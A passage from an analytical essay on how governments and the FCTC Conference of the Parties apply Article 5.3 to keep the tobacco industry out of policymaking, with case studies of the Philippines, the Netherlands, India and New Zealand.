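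The Parties could also make the advice binding internationally by adopting a protocol on Article 5.3. The guidelines allow the COP to consider one in the light of experience, but the Parties have not adopted one. In March 2026, more than seventeen years after the guidelines were adopted, WHO published a synthesis of six interviews with people who campaign for Article 5.3 (WHO 2026). It describes the article as "widely recognized but unevenly operationalized" and calls for binding measures that apply to the whole of a government.

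### A company asks to discuss cigarette tax

Suppose a finance ministry plans to raise the cigarette tax in its next budget. A cigarette company writes that the increase will send smokers to the black market, and asks for an hour-long meeting with the officials in charge.

Officials outside the health ministry may think that Article 5.3 doesn't concern them. Drawing on 115 interviews in Ethiopia, India and Uganda, Ralston and colleagues found that people outside health departments often accepted that the industry's interests conflicted with public health but knew little about the rules. An official at Ethiopia's revenue and customs authority told them that "interactions don't lead to interference" and that a public servant has to listen to complaints. The guidelines recognise a country's sovereign right to set its own taxes, but they also cover the finance ministry because the treaty treats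 tobacco tax as a way of reducing smoking.

The ministry should then decide whether it needs the meeting, because the guidelines recommend contact "only when and to the extent strictly necessary" for effective regulation. A meeting for the company to argue for a lower rate would not meet this test. The ministry might have a better reason if it were redesigning tax stamps and needed to know how quickly the factory could fit new machines. Even then, it could ask in writing. It could also use its legal powers to demand production and sales figures, with penalties for false ones.

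The guidelines do not define their most important phrase, "strictly necessary". So an official who likes meeting companies can consider almost any conversation necessary, while a cautious one may refuse a useful technical discussion. Ralston and colleagues found that India had adopted guidance on which interactions count as necessary, but Ethiopia and Uganda had not.

If the ministry decides to go ahead, it should check that its own people have no financial interest in tobacco and keep anyone employed by the industry off the committee that advises it on the tax. Nobody should accept lunch, travel or any other gift from the company. Where possible, the ministry should announce the discussion in advance and hold it in public. A hearing open to health groups, shopkeepers and independent economists would be better than a private meeting with one company, and would let them challenge the company's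 claims about smuggling. WHO treated the companies in much the same way in October 2000.

During the discussion, officials can ask questions and take the company's evidence. They should turn down a draft of the tax law, free help with writing it, or a promise to limit sales to minors in exchange for dropping the tax increase. The company may also offer its own system for tracking cigarettes, as Philip Morris International and its competitors did with Codentify. The ministry should refuse it and buy or build one that the industry does not control. It also should not give the company a special tax exemption.

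Afterwards the ministry should publish a record of the discussion. The guidelines do not specify what the record must contain or how soon it must appear. A useful one would name everyone who attended, summarise what each side said, and include the documents the company handed over, apart from genuine trade secrets. If the company told journalists that it was "working with the government" on tobacco tax, the ministry should publicly correct the claim. If one of the officials later planned to take a job with the company, they should have to tell the ministry.

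The company can still publish its objections, and the ministry can still decide that the tax is too high. The guidelines mainly take away the company's chance to make its case in private, where nobody else can check its figures. The ministry loses some convenience, and perhaps an occasional frank answer that a company would not give in public. The loss is probably small for cigarette tax, because the ministry already has its own revenue data and can commission an independent estimate of smuggling.

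## Keeping the industry out of the treaty's own meetings

The guidelines advise governments to leave tobacco industry employees off their delegations to the COP. The Parties went much further at the meetings themselves. The rules they adopted at COP1 in 2006 made sessions public by default, but within a decade the Parties were routinely excluding the public and the press while letting health NGOs stay.

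### From public seats to "open" sessions

Under the original rules, as Jacob describes them, anyone could attend a public session. Restricted sessions admitted only the Parties and essential staff, and could be held only for a specific purpose and in exceptional circumstances. Tobacco companies had no official place at either kind of session, but their employees could sit in the public seats.

*A Chilling Example* describes the seating at COP4, held in Uruguay in November 2010. Thirty-six chairs stood behind a blue velvet rope at the back of a hotel ballroom. The people in them could listen to the plenary sessions but not speak, and most represented tobacco companies or allied groups. The three researchers who wrote the paper sat among the 752 official participants because they had come with groups linked to the Alliance.

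Governments negotiating the protocol on illicit trade had already shut the public out at three sessions in a row, the last in 2012. At COP5, in Seoul that November, the public could not attend the closing plenary, a first for the treaty according to Tobacco Reporter's *Interpol denied observer status at WHO anti-tobacco meeting in Seoul* (2012). Jacob found that nearly all the meetings of COP5's subsidiary bodies, which do most of the detailed work, were also closed to the public and the press. NGOs could still attend, an arrangement the rules did not provide for.

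An Australian delegate later said that large numbers of industry representatives in the public seats had prompted these closures. But the closures had also kept out academics and students, and the Parties had wasted working time arguing about them. At COP6, in Moscow in October 2014, Australia therefore proposed that members of the public sign a declaration that they had no ties to the industry. Koddermann (2014), who reported from the conference for Philip Morris International in emails that later leaked, wrote that several Parties objected because nobody could check such declarations. According to the same emails, Panama, Kenya, the EU, Brazil and others wanted to exclude the public altogether, no Party disagreed, and the visitors had to leave.

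Koddermann noted that journalists could stay, at least that day. Tobacco Reporter's *'Blatant lack of transparency' at COP6* (2014) records Japan Tobacco International's complaint that the Parties had shut out "some media representatives". The session's official report settled the question by counting journalists as members of the public.

Before COP6 ended, the Parties amended their rules to create a third kind of session, called "open", which admitted governments, international organisations and accredited NGOs but not the public. The name is misleading. In a 2023 decision about a short online session, the Parties explained that it would be "open and therefore not suitable to be webcast live".

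The Parties kept the public and the press out again at COP7, in Delhi in 2016, and at COP8, in Geneva in 2018, according to *COP8 transparency and open dialogue absent*, an article in the trade magazine Tobacco Asia. Accredited journalists returned at COP9. The current rule, which appears in WHO FCTC's *Possible amendments to the Rules of Procedure* (2023), lets them into open sessions unless the Parties decide otherwise. Even so, at COP10, in February 2024, only delegations and civil society groups knew the conference's decisions until the closing plenary, according to Action on Smoking and Health's *Global Progress achieved at WHO tobacco treaty negotiations in Panama* (2024).

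Australia's proposal for signed declarations deserved more serious consideration. A lobbyist could have lied on the declaration, but the lie would have been a clear reason to expel them. The Parties later accepted signed declarations from NGOs, which are no easier to check.

Outsiders also lost much of the written record. Researchers at COP4 could compare their notes with published summaries of each country's position, but at COP5 the Parties stopped summarising each speaker's contribution in the subsidiary bodies. To save money, the treaty's secretariat also proposed dropping the verbatim records of plenary sessions, which it acknowledged cost only about $20,000 to $25,000. The Parties kept the verbatim records, and WHO FCTC (2025) lists them for COP11. But delegates do most of their bargaining in committee, so a voter can read a delegate's plenary speech without learning that the delegate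 spent the week blocking a text. The public now depends on the Alliance's daily bulletin, which partly fills the gap but gives one side's account of the debate.

### Declarations of interest

Emptying the public seats did not keep industry-friendly people out of delegations. Italy's delegation to COP6 included Carlo Sacchetto, who had a history of representing pro-tobacco interests, according to Tobacco Tactics' *History of Interference during COP and MOP*. Before COP7, the secretariat proposed that all delegates and observers fill in a declaration of interest and that the conference deny credentials to delegates with ties to the industry. Corporate Accountability campaigned for this, as did a group of government delegates, who complained in an open letter of the industry's "repeated attempts to infiltrate and undermine" the meetings (reprinted in Corporate Accountability's *Letter from government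 delegates*).

Other governments replied that Article 5.3 does not limit whom a country may send. WHO FCTC's *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers* (2018) records that COP7 could not agree on the forms, or on the earlier practice of barring delegates directly affiliated with the industry, and made no decision.

As a compromise for COP8, the Parties' elected officers drafted a form on which delegates would state that they had not worked for the industry in the past five years and had no professional relationship with it, apart from the contact public officials need to regulate it. The form was voluntary for governments and compulsory for NGOs, which could lose their observer status over a conflict of interest. Some governments wanted it to be compulsory for delegations too, according to sources cited in Devex's *At anti-tobacco conference, a race to beat industry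 tactics*.

COP8 adopted a milder requirement for governments. The Association of European Cancer Leagues' *WHO 8th Tobacco Conference concludes with new strategy* reports that each Party must declare that it followed Article 5.3 and its guidelines in choosing its delegation, while observers must submit declarations of interest. In the wording that the WHO FCTC secretariat supplied in 2025 for the meeting of the protocol's Parties, a government states that it "has observed" Article 5.3 and "has been mindful of" the advice on delegations, so it can sign and still send almost anyone.

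Campaigners have tried to make up for this with peer pressure. At COP10 the African, American and South-East Asian regions urged other Parties to file individual forms, according to Corporate Accountability's *Safeguarding public health from Big Tobacco* (2025). Corporate Accountability (2023) advertised a button that delegates could wear if they had filed theirs. Two former senior officials of the Philippine tobacco agency still sat on their country's delegation to COP11.

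### Interpol

In 2011, Interpol accepted €15 million from Philip Morris International to cover three years from July 2012. This was about 8% of Interpol's budget each year. Tobacco Tactics' *INTERPOL* gives 25%, but that compares the three-year total with one year's budget. Interpol also agreed to promote access to Codentify, the cigarette-marking system that Philip Morris had developed and licensed to its competitors.

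Interpol applied for observer status at COP5, where the Parties adopted the protocol on illicit trade. They deferred the application and asked their elected officers to look into it. In July 2013 Interpol sent a letter explaining its safeguards, and the WHO FCTC officers attached part of the letter to their report. COP6 refused the application. The EU and speakers for three other regions opposed it, and Koddermann reported that no Party spoke in its favour. Brazil's treaty commission, Conicq (2014), said the deal involved a conflict of interest and was inconsistent with Article 5.3 and the protocol.

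Jacob treats the refusal as a clear case of exclusion gone too far. He describes Interpol's work with the companies as "innocuous collaboration" on tracking their products, but does not mention the €15 million. The money matters because the protocol requires a system for tracking cigarettes and forbids governments to delegate their duties to the industry. Codentify was the industry's candidate for that system. It was mainly used to detect counterfeits, which made up only 7% of the illicit market in 2011 and 2012, according to customs seizure data that Tobacco Tactics cites. The companies' own cigarettes made up about 70%. Interpol had a contract to promote Codentify, so it was a poor source of neutral advice on how to track those cigarettes.

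The refusal probably did the Parties little harm. They had already adopted the protocol, and they could still ask Interpol for evidence without making it an observer. The deal expired in June 2015, eight months after COP6, and the two sides did not renew it. WHO FCTC's *Applications for the status of observer to the Meeting of the Parties* (2024) shows that the protocol's Parties admitted a different crime-fighting body, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, in 2024.

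### The farmers' organisation

COP6 also refused to admit the World Farmers' Organisation, while the Parties were considering how to help tobacco growers find other livelihoods. Jacob writes that the Parties excluded farmers' associations solely because of their economic interest in tobacco, but delegates gave other reasons in speeches cited in his footnotes. India, speaking for the South-East Asian region, thought admission "premature" without safeguards against links to the industry. Kenya, speaking for Africa, feared that companies would enter through the organisation. It added that the applicant had shown no expertise in helping growers switch crops, and could be considered again once it had evidence of work supporting tobacco control.

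The fear had some basis, since the tobacco companies had organised the International Tobacco Growers' Association for this purpose. But the speeches Jacob quotes contain no evidence that the World Farmers' Organisation took money or instructions from the companies. Kenya's condition was also hard for a farmers' group to meet, because the group had to support tobacco control before it could speak for people whom tobacco control might put out of work.

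This decision was the least justified of the exclusions at COP6. Jacob compares it to excluding trade unions from the International Labour Organization. The comparison is imperfect, because that organisation was designed to give unions and employers formal seats, but he is right that an economic interest is often a reason to listen to someone. The Parties could have invited growers to a hearing, as WHO did in October 2000, without giving any organisation a permanent place.

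### Officials of state tobacco companies

State tobacco companies, which the guidelines treat like private ones, posed a harder problem. According to Jacob, the secretariat's proposal for COP7 covered delegates with ties to state monopolies or even links to tobacco farmers. He objects that governments have a sovereign right to choose their delegates, and that the monopolies have useful knowledge of subjects such as smuggling.

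The monopolies' knowledge is a weak reason to put their staff on a delegation, because a government can ask its own company for information beforehand. The argument from sovereignty is stronger, since the treaty's members are states and the treaty needs those that own cigarette companies. GSTHR's *Tobacco harm reduction and the FCTC*, a critique by advocates of safer nicotine products, points out that China's state company sells 46% of the world's cigarettes. Japan, Thailand, Vietnam, Egypt and Iran also own all or a significant share of tobacco companies, and all of these countries can attend the COP.

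Excluding a state tobacco company's staff from a delegation cannot make the government's position independent of its tobacco revenue. At COP4, China tried to weaken a declaration on health and trade by deleting a reference to the treaty's guidelines, and gave way only when Latin American delegates threatened to call a vote. A diplomat with no connection to the state company could have argued the same position on the government's instructions. The rule may still be worth having because it keeps company staff from hearing other governments' private bargaining.

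### Jacob's case against secrecy

Jacob's wider complaint is that the COP has departed from the norms of international lawmaking. He is not surprised that health officials who hope to bind their own governments prefer to work unobserved. The only outsiders admitted are NGOs that agree with them. He proposes replacing exclusion with disclosure of economic interests.

Jacob bases his standard on recommendations published in 2004 by the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners. They call for international organisations to decide by public vote as a general rule, give reasons for their decisions, and hold as few closed meetings as possible. He adds that the UN General Assembly streams nearly all its meetings online. The 2015 Paris climate conference admitted journalists and thousands of organisations, including industry groups, and Jacob attributes part of the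 conference's success to this openness.

The Paris example proves little, because the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009 also admitted thousands of observers and failed. The Association's recommendations are also not binding. The Parties can change their own rules by consensus, so his legal objection is strongest for COP5, where they closed meetings in a way that no rule yet allowed.

Findings by researchers on the other side support his complaint about like-minded NGOs. Sircar, Yadav and Bialous (2021), in *Assessing sector representation of non-state actors*, counted 43 organisations that applied for observer status between COP2 and COP8. The Parties accepted all six applicants at the first two of those conferences, but only 11 of the 37 after that. The rejected applicants included industry front groups, but also tobacco control groups that worked in too small an area. NGOs that already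 had observer status had to show they were advancing the treaty's goals to keep it. From COP3 onwards, only 11 to 13 NGOs attended each conference, and few worked on anything except health.

Sircar and colleagues want the Parties to bring in more groups from outside health, though not the tobacco industry. They also found that many UN agencies with a plausible interest in tobacco had stayed away, so exclusion does not fully explain why participation is so narrow. At COP8 the Parties adopted criteria for judging applications. WHO's *Strengthening synergies between the World Health Assembly and the Conference* describes the criteria as a response to growing numbers from the industry and its front groups.

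The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control (2025) responds to the charge of secrecy by saying that COP sessions are meetings of sovereign governments and that observers attend under clear rules. This explains why companies have no right to take part, but it is a poor reason for keeping out a student who only wants to listen. The Alliance also gains influence from being one of the few groups admitted.

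### Could delegates speak freely?

The best argument for closing the meetings came from delegates. At COP6 a Ugandan delegate said that members of delegations "could not contribute because of big tobacco being among the public", and warned that some might be unable to give their opinions because of the industry's political power in their capitals. A health official from a small country might reasonably worry that a tobacco company would report a remark to the finance minister.

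COP4 partly tests this claim, because industry representatives were watching. Philip Morris had just begun an arbitration case against Uruguay over its packaging rules. Uruguay proposed a declaration affirming the right to put public health first, and 14 of the 17 delegations that joined the debate supported it. Jamaica's delegate recited lines about a person who watches a neighbour being beaten and does nothing. These delegates were plainly not intimidated. But the Ugandan delegate was worried about those who kept quiet, and the debate cannot show how many did.

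Closed meetings also have a drawback for the governments that delegates represent. They shield officials from scrutiny by their own colleagues as well as from company pressure. If a health official departs from instructions, the finance minister has a legitimate interest in knowing.

### Philip Morris and the closed conferences

Reuters' *Documents reveal Philip Morris campaign to subvert the world's antismoking treaty* (July 2017) described a secret lobbying operation by Philip Morris across the Americas, Africa and Asia. Reuters journalists had seen thousands of pages of internal documents and reported from 14 countries. According to Tobacco in Australia's *10A.8.1 Input to consultation processes*, the documents date from 2009 to 2016, and in them the company called the treaty a "regulatory runaway train" driven by "anti-tobacco extremists". The campaign relied heavily on influencing national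 delegations. For example, Philip Morris met Vietnamese representatives during COP7, though it had no access to the conference.

Koddermann's emails show how well the company could follow a conference that had expelled the public. On the first day of COP6, he told colleagues which governments had opposed Interpol, what the head of the secretariat had said that afternoon, and what each committee would discuss the next morning. He had also gone through the list of participants. Of 133 delegations, 49 included officials from ministries other than health, 17 of them from agriculture and 11 from industry and trade. A lobbyist seeking a sympathetic hearing would naturally start with those ministries.

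On the last day, Koddermann reported that the decision on trade met "all of our trade related campaign objectives". The Parties had not declared that health came before trade or recommended taking tobacco out of trade agreements. Executives also claimed credit for weaker measures in other emails, according to the version of the Reuters story on the Philippine site Interaksyon.

Staff who run a lobbying campaign have a reason to tell their employer that it worked. The EU and other governments had their own objections to putting health above trade, and had raised them during the original negotiations and again at COP4, so Philip Morris might have got the same result without lobbying. The emails are better evidence of access than of influence. They show that closing the public seats in Moscow did not stop the company from finding out what was happening or campaigning on the outcome.

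### Did influence fall or move?

Nobody has measured the industry's influence before and after the closures. Health Policy Watch's *Tobacco Conference of Parties adopts new decision on curbing environmental impacts* reports that campaigners at COP10 thought the conference had far less corporate lobbying than the UN climate summit in Dubai two months earlier. They were probably right, and this helps small delegations, which do not have to deal with lobbyists between sessions. But the same article reports that the Brazilian delegation let industry representatives into its daily briefings, where they argued for the tobacco trade.

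The pattern was similar at COP11, where 160 Parties met in Geneva in November 2025, according to PAHO's *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment, liability* (2025). Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* reports that the International Tobacco Growers' Association came to the city with growers from Kazakhstan and several European countries. SEATCA's *Tobacco industry targets WHO FCTC COP and MOP negotiations* quotes the treaty's secretariat warning of "a deliberate strategy to try to derail consensus". The headline of Health Policy Watch's *Unprecedented levels of industry interference stalls regulations on new tobacco products* suggests that thirteen years of closed meetings had not solved the problem. Campaigners tend to count any industry-friendly speech as interference, so "unprecedented" may overstate the change. Still, governments clearly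 brought the industry's arguments into the meetings despite the closures.

Most of this lobbying would have happened even without the closures. Companies were already approaching finance and agriculture ministers during the original negotiations, when they had little access to the talks. The closures removed the easiest and most visible way of influencing the COP but did not affect the more effective ones.

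The public lost more than the companies did, because Philip Morris could pay people to follow the conference and talk to delegates. A local newspaper or a university department usually cannot, and it has no committee records to read afterwards. In 2023 the secretariat proposed writing live webcasts of plenary sessions into the rules, subject to the Parties' approval at each conference. Webcasts would let companies watch again without giving them badges or seats near the delegates, but would not cover the committees.

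## Article 5.3 in four countries: the Philippines, the Netherlands, India and New Zealand

Companies do most of their lobbying in national capitals, where closing the COP has no effect and each government decides how to carry out Article 5.3. Most governments have done little. Even where governments have adopted rules, it is hard to tell how much difference the rules have made.

### The overall record

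Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, made the most thorough count. They checked 155 Parties against 24 of the 34 recommendations as of January 2015. Their sources were governments' own reports to the treaty's secretariat, national laws, codes of conduct and World Bank data. They left out ten recommendations, mostly because these overlapped with others or dealt with subsidies and state-owned companies. A Party earned a point for each recommendation it had carried out, fully or in part. The average score was 16%, or about four recommendations. Only eight Parties had carried out more than half.

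Governments earned many of these points through existing general rules on officials' conflicts of interest, political donations or lobbying that happened to match parts of the guidelines. Thirty-one Parties reported that they had done nothing under Article 5.3 although they had such rules. Contact between officials and the industry, the subject most people associate with the article, was completely unregulated in most cases, from 59% in the Americas to 89% in Africa. Governments that did restrict contact usually did so only for the health ministry and did not mention lobbyists or front groups.

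The 16% could be too low, because the researchers got only 15 replies from the 104 governments they emailed for details, relied on Google Translate for many documents, and could easily have missed unwritten habits. It could also be too high, because they gave a partial measure the same point as a complete one. The count is more than a decade old, but governments' own reports do not suggest a large change since then. In the researchers' sample, 104 Parties said they had taken some action. By 2025, the number of countries reporting at least one measure was 102, according to Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the World Health Organization*.

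The main current measure is the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, in which New Zealand fell from 2nd to 53rd. The Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control, an advocacy group in Bangkok, publishes it every two years with STOP, an industry watchdog. Civil society groups in each country answer a questionnaire based on the guidelines. According to a note in the New Zealand report on the Global Tobacco Index site, the groups use only public information and score from 0 to 5, with 5 the most interference. The overall score runs from 0 to 100.

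The 2025 edition covered 100 countries. Of the 90 also in the 2023 edition, 46 got worse and 34 improved. TabakNee's *Why the Netherlands scores so well on the Global Tobacco Index* (2025) lists Brunei, Palau, Botswana, Finland, the Netherlands and Ethiopia as the best performers, with 35 points or fewer. The Dominican Republic, Switzerland, the United States, Georgia and Japan did worst, with 86 or more.

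The index is more useful as a collection of incidents than as a ranking. A government that discloses its meetings gives critics material that a secretive government withholds, although the questionnaire also penalises secrecy. Different groups score different countries, and some are presumably stricter than others. The index also counts delayed tax rises and weakened laws as signs of interference, so using the scores to show that interference weakens laws is circular.

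### The Philippines

The Philippines has one of the stricter rules on paper. In 2010 the Civil Service Commission, the constitutional body that governs public employment, and the Department of Health issued a joint circular to protect the bureaucracy from the tobacco industry. Under the circular, officials are to deal with the industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it, and to do so openly. Fooks and colleagues note that it advises officials to avoid all "non-mediated exchanges".

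Sy (2025), in *Handbook on the Implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3*, groups the Philippine circular with the administrative guidance of Britain, Canada and Australia, which slightly understates its force. Australia's guidance carries no statutory penalties and does not require officials to publish their meetings. The Philippine circular comes from the body responsible for civil service discipline and covers government employees far outside the health department.

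The circular had at least one early success. HealthJustice (2012), a Philippine legal advocacy group, reported that the Bureau of Customs cited it when refusing to renew a partnership agreement with Philip Morris. Customs agencies are among the hardest government bodies to separate from tobacco companies, which offer them information and training on smuggling.

The circular could not change other agencies' mandates. The National Tobacco Administration, which is attached to the Department of Agriculture, regulates the tobacco trade but is also supposed to develop it and raise growers' incomes. An official there can reasonably say that meeting manufacturers to discuss next year's crop is part of the job. The tobacco control law of 2003 also created an Inter-Agency Committee on Tobacco to oversee the law's enforcement, and reserved a seat on it for the industry, which went to the manufacturers'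 association, the Philippine Tobacco Institute. A circular cannot override a statute, so the industry stayed on the committee. Corporate Accountability gave the committee its Marlboro Man Award in 2012.

The country's treaty delegations had the same problem. At COP4, a few months after the circular, the Philippine delegation argued the industry's case and received the Dirty Ashtray award. For COP5 in 2012, the government left the National Tobacco Administration out of its delegation, and the Alliance gave the Philippines an Orchid award as the conference opened. HealthJustice called it "a remarkable moment in the history of public health" and thanked the president and the two agencies behind the circular.

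That was premature, as the Philippines received another Dirty Ashtray the same year. It had won the Orchid for its choice of personnel, which any later government could reverse. Former officials of the tobacco agency have since sat on the delegation. TabakNee lists the Philippines among the countries whose results on the index worsened most between 2023 and 2025.

The circular does not bind Congress either, because the Civil Service Commission does not discipline elected politicians. In 2022 a law moved the regulation of vapes from the Food and Drug Administration to the trade department and lowered the minimum purchase age from 21 to 18, over the health department's objections. The Philippine rule has therefore worked best where dealing with the industry was optional, as at the customs bureau, and has done little where a law or the president's own policy required officials to support the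 tobacco industry.

### The Netherlands

While a Dutch civil servant chaired the working group that drafted the Article 5.3 guidelines, the Dutch health ministry was becoming friendlier to tobacco companies. Hans Hoogervorst, health minister until 2007, had refused them regular meetings and told them that the treaty limited contact to practical matters, such as how long they would have to adapt to a new rule. His successor, Ab Klink, met them within months of taking office. According to the industry, the ministry's top civil servant agreed in 2010 to tell the companies about new policies before the public. Klink could abandon Hoogervorst's approach without repealing anything because the government had never made it a formal rule.

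In September 2014 the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, a small campaign group, sued the Dutch state for breaking Article 5.3. The University of Groningen's *Court decision concerning close ties between Dutch government and tobacco industry* describes the foundation's evidence as many documents showing close and frequent contact between the industry and parts of government, including the health ministry.

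The district court in The Hague rejected the claim on 9 November 2015. Tobacco Control Laws' *Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation v. Netherlands* (2015) gives two reasons: Article 5.3 has no direct effect, and its requirements are not clear enough. The reasons are closely connected because a Dutch court can enforce a treaty clause directly, even against a national law, only if the clause is precise enough for a judge to apply without further legislation.

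Another clause of the same treaty had passed this test. The Dutch government had exempted small cafés from the smoking ban. Tobacco Control Laws reports that the Supreme Court found the exemption illegal because the treaty's smoke-free requirements were detailed enough to bind the country directly. A judge can easily tell whether people may smoke in a café, but it is much harder to tell whether a government has "acted to protect" its policies, since it can do so in several ways. The text that governments agreed in 2003 is vague, so the court in The Hague was probably right.

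The foundation got much of what it wanted anyway. On 24 September 2015 Martin van Rijn, the junior health minister, sent parliament a document clarifying how the government would apply Article 5.3. The hearing was four days later, according to van Dam (2015), who wrote to parliament for the foundation. In his covering letter, *Tabaksbeleid* (Ministerie van VWS, 2015), van Rijn acknowledges that he drew up the document partly because of a conversation with the foundation about its lawsuit. This is unusually direct evidence that a campaign changed a government's practice.

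Under the new rules, the government as a default has no contact with the tobacco industry unless it is needed to settle technical questions about carrying out a policy already adopted. Van Rijn promised to write to every ministry, province and municipality, to publish reports of permitted meetings, and to set up a central point where officials could get advice. He also urged other authorities to publish their emails and letters to and from the industry, as far as the law allowed. Rijksoverheid's *Protocol over de wijze van omgang met de tabaksindustrie* (2016) later gave officials a two-page guide.

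In WHO's *Voices of Local Advocates* (2025), Ingrid Zweep, a legal adviser at the health ministry, describes how the system works. Tobacco companies can first comment on a new regulation when the draft goes online for public consultation, at the same time as everyone else. The finance ministry has reduced its many points of contact with them over tobacco tax to one meeting a year, on subjects such as tax stamps. Every five years the health ministry sends a reminder to more than 400 public authorities.

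The reminders seem necessary. In 2018 a parliamentary question revealed that ministries were slow to publish their contacts with the industry, and the government had to write to them again. The infrastructure ministry joined an industry scheme to clear cigarette butts from beaches, to which the companies mainly contributed branded ashtrays, but pulled out after the health ministry objected. The industry complained about the rules to the national ombudsman, who decided in 2020 that there was nothing to investigate.

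Zweep, who is describing her own ministry's work, considers Article 5.3 well observed. TabakNee, which belongs to the foundation that sued, broadly agrees about the ministries, so her claim is more credible than most official self-assessments. But TabakNee complains that customs officials still deal with the industry unnecessarily under a memorandum of understanding, and that the government twice postponed a ban on flavoured vapes.

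Both see parliament as the main gap. The House of Representatives accepts that Article 5.3 applies to its members but will not limit their contact with tobacco companies, arguing that MPs must be able to hear everyone they represent. In 2021 it left the matter to each MP's judgement. During a debate in December 2024, the head of the cigarette manufacturers' association was in the public gallery, texting the spokesman of the far-right PVV.

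MPs have a better case than civil servants for meeting people who sell tobacco, because a shopkeeper who thinks a sales ban will ruin her business should be able to tell her representative. But MPs can listen without meeting in private, and the House could let its members meet anyone they like as long as they publish the meetings.

### India

India has never adopted a national, government-wide rule on Article 5.3. Its central government also has conflicting roles in tobacco. The Tobacco Board, under the commerce ministry, exists to promote the crop and its export, and state-owned insurers have long held a large stake in ITC, the country's biggest cigarette company.

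In 2010 the Institute of Public Health, an NGO in Bangalore, went to the High Court of Karnataka over the Tobacco Board's support for an international tobacco industry conference in the city. The Board withdrew its support after the case, *Institute of Public Health v. Union of India*, came to court. The withdrawal ended one sponsorship but gave officials elsewhere no general rule to follow. In 2020 the national health ministry adopted a code of conduct on dealing with the industry, but it covered only officials under the ministry's authority.

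The states have been more active. Punjab issued the first state policy in July 2015, and 23 of India's 36 states and territories had one by 2025. Bhojani and colleagues studied 17 of them, which hold nearly three-quarters of the population. In 2023 they surveyed one tobacco control specialist in each state, and in 2024 they held group discussions with 258 people, about two-thirds of them from government.

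Most of these policies were orders or circulars from a senior official in the state health department. Participants thought a state cabinet decision would have had more authority. In one state, the heads of district administrations ignored the policy because someone too junior had signed it. In another, the department sent its order to all the district heads, but only five passed it on to other departments. In nine of the 17 states, hardly anyone outside the health department knew the policy existed.

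Most states had provided for a committee to oversee the policy, but only six or seven of these committees were active (the study's text and table give different numbers). One participant said a committee had not met since it was formed. Officials also complained that the orders did not define the tobacco industry or explain how to handle a violation.

When someone did complain, a letter was often enough to resolve the matter. Eight states reported acting on violations, nearly all of which involved money or favours from tobacco companies. Tamil Nadu's education department stopped schools from accepting industry support for a spelling competition, and officials in Meghalaya persuaded a university not to take research funding. In Karnataka, a company offered to build a hospital in partnership with the state, but the plan did not go ahead after the tobacco control unit warned senior officials.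 Uttar Pradesh received between eight and ten complaints and resolved all but two, one of which was about tobacco advertisements on public buses.

Companies in India have a particular reason to make such offers, because national law requires large firms to spend money on social projects. *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) describes a tension between this law and the guidelines, which advise governments to refuse the industry's charity. A headteacher who has no money for desks and has never seen an order to refuse such offers may accept one.

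The state policies have helped officials refuse gifts, but their effect on lobbying is much less certain. Participants in some states said visible approaches to senior health officials had stopped, but in two states they thought the companies had moved to junior officials, sometimes through front groups. In another, the companies went directly to politicians. Nobody was monitoring the industry systematically, so contact may have become harder to see rather than less frequent.

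The study also relied on people with a stake in the policies. The lead author works at the institute that brought the 2010 case, and most of his co-authors work for Vital Strategies, which campaigns for tobacco control. The researchers briefed participants on industry interference before asking about it. Their findings about committees that never met are probably more reliable than the benefits they reported, because they had less reason to look for inactive committees than for benefits.

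### New Zealand

Melissa-Jade Gregan and colleagues at the University of Auckland published a study of New Zealand in August 2026. They interviewed 21 politicians, officials, political journalists and public health experts, and examined government papers, ministers' published diaries and internal company documents. They concluded that the government had never properly carried out Article 5.3. The government largely limited itself to one of the 34 measures in the guidelines, a register of meetings with the industry, and only the Ministry of Health and the customs service kept such a register.

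New Zealand would probably have scored higher than one out of 34 under the method used by Fooks and colleagues, which gave credit for general rules on gifts and donations. But an official at the Treasury or the trade ministry still did not have to record a meeting with a cigarette company.

National Committee Against Smoking's *New Zealand* (2026), a French campaign group's account of the study, gives examples of industry approaches outside the two agencies. In 2018 and 2019 Philip Morris International offered its heated tobacco products to public hospitals for trials with patients who wanted to quit. One hospital director said the hospital had no policy on dealing with the industry, and the health ministry reminded hospitals of Article 5.3 only after the press took an interest. The company also asked an advisory group attached to the Treasury and the tax authority for a lower tax on the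 same products. JUUL, the American vaping company, made no progress with health ministry officials in 2019, so it approached MPs from several parties.

The politicians interviewed knew little about the duty, including some who worked on tobacco policy, and one admitted not knowing about it. When they decided whether to meet a company, they thought mainly about how the meeting would look in the newspapers. One also thought it undemocratic to turn anyone away. Some did not count an approach about smuggling as lobbying. The guidelines make no exception for smuggling, but an MP could understandably see such a meeting as helping the police.

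Embarrassment restrains politicians up to a point, as the Dirty Ashtray shows. But this works only if a journalist finds out, and New Zealand has no general duty to disclose lobbying. As Gregan pointed out in comments published by Almeida, rules can't protect anything if people don't know about them.

The researchers held the interviews between March 2021 and May 2023, under a Labour government. New Zealand had almost no formal protection, yet during that time Parliament passed what was probably the strictest tobacco law in the world, and the 2023 index then ranked the country second.

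The most likely explanation is that the ministers in charge did not want to help the companies, so the lack of rules did not matter much. It began to matter when voters replaced those ministers in October 2023. *Aotearoa plummets from 2nd to 53rd in Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Shields, Ball, Gregan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the fall in the ranking to the repeal of the law, a tax cut on heated tobacco that officials had advised against, and movement of people between politics and the industry. *Looking back and planning ahead*, an article on the repeal, found that MPs in the new coalition regularly used the industry's arguments to defend it, "whether intentional or not". This is weak evidence of influence, because an MP can believe that a ban will expand the black market without having heard it from a cigarette company.

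In May 2025 Labour, then in opposition, proposed a bill to write Article 5.3 into law, ban government support for the industry and require openness about tobacco lobbying. The Cancer Society (2025), which compiles New Zealand's part of the index, welcomed the bill but doubted that an opposition bill would get enough votes. The bill would have made meetings with the companies easier to discover, but it would have been less likely to save the 2022 law, since a coalition with a majority can repeal a health measure for its own reasons.

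### What separates the stronger cases from the weaker

The Dutch rule covers every ministry and requires officials to publish any remaining contact with the tobacco industry, and a watchdog is willing to sue. New Zealand also has public registers, but only at two agencies, and it has no general limit on contact. The Dutch government was in much the same position before 2015, and its policy changed with each health minister. A written rule makes it harder for a new minister to quietly resume contact with the industry.

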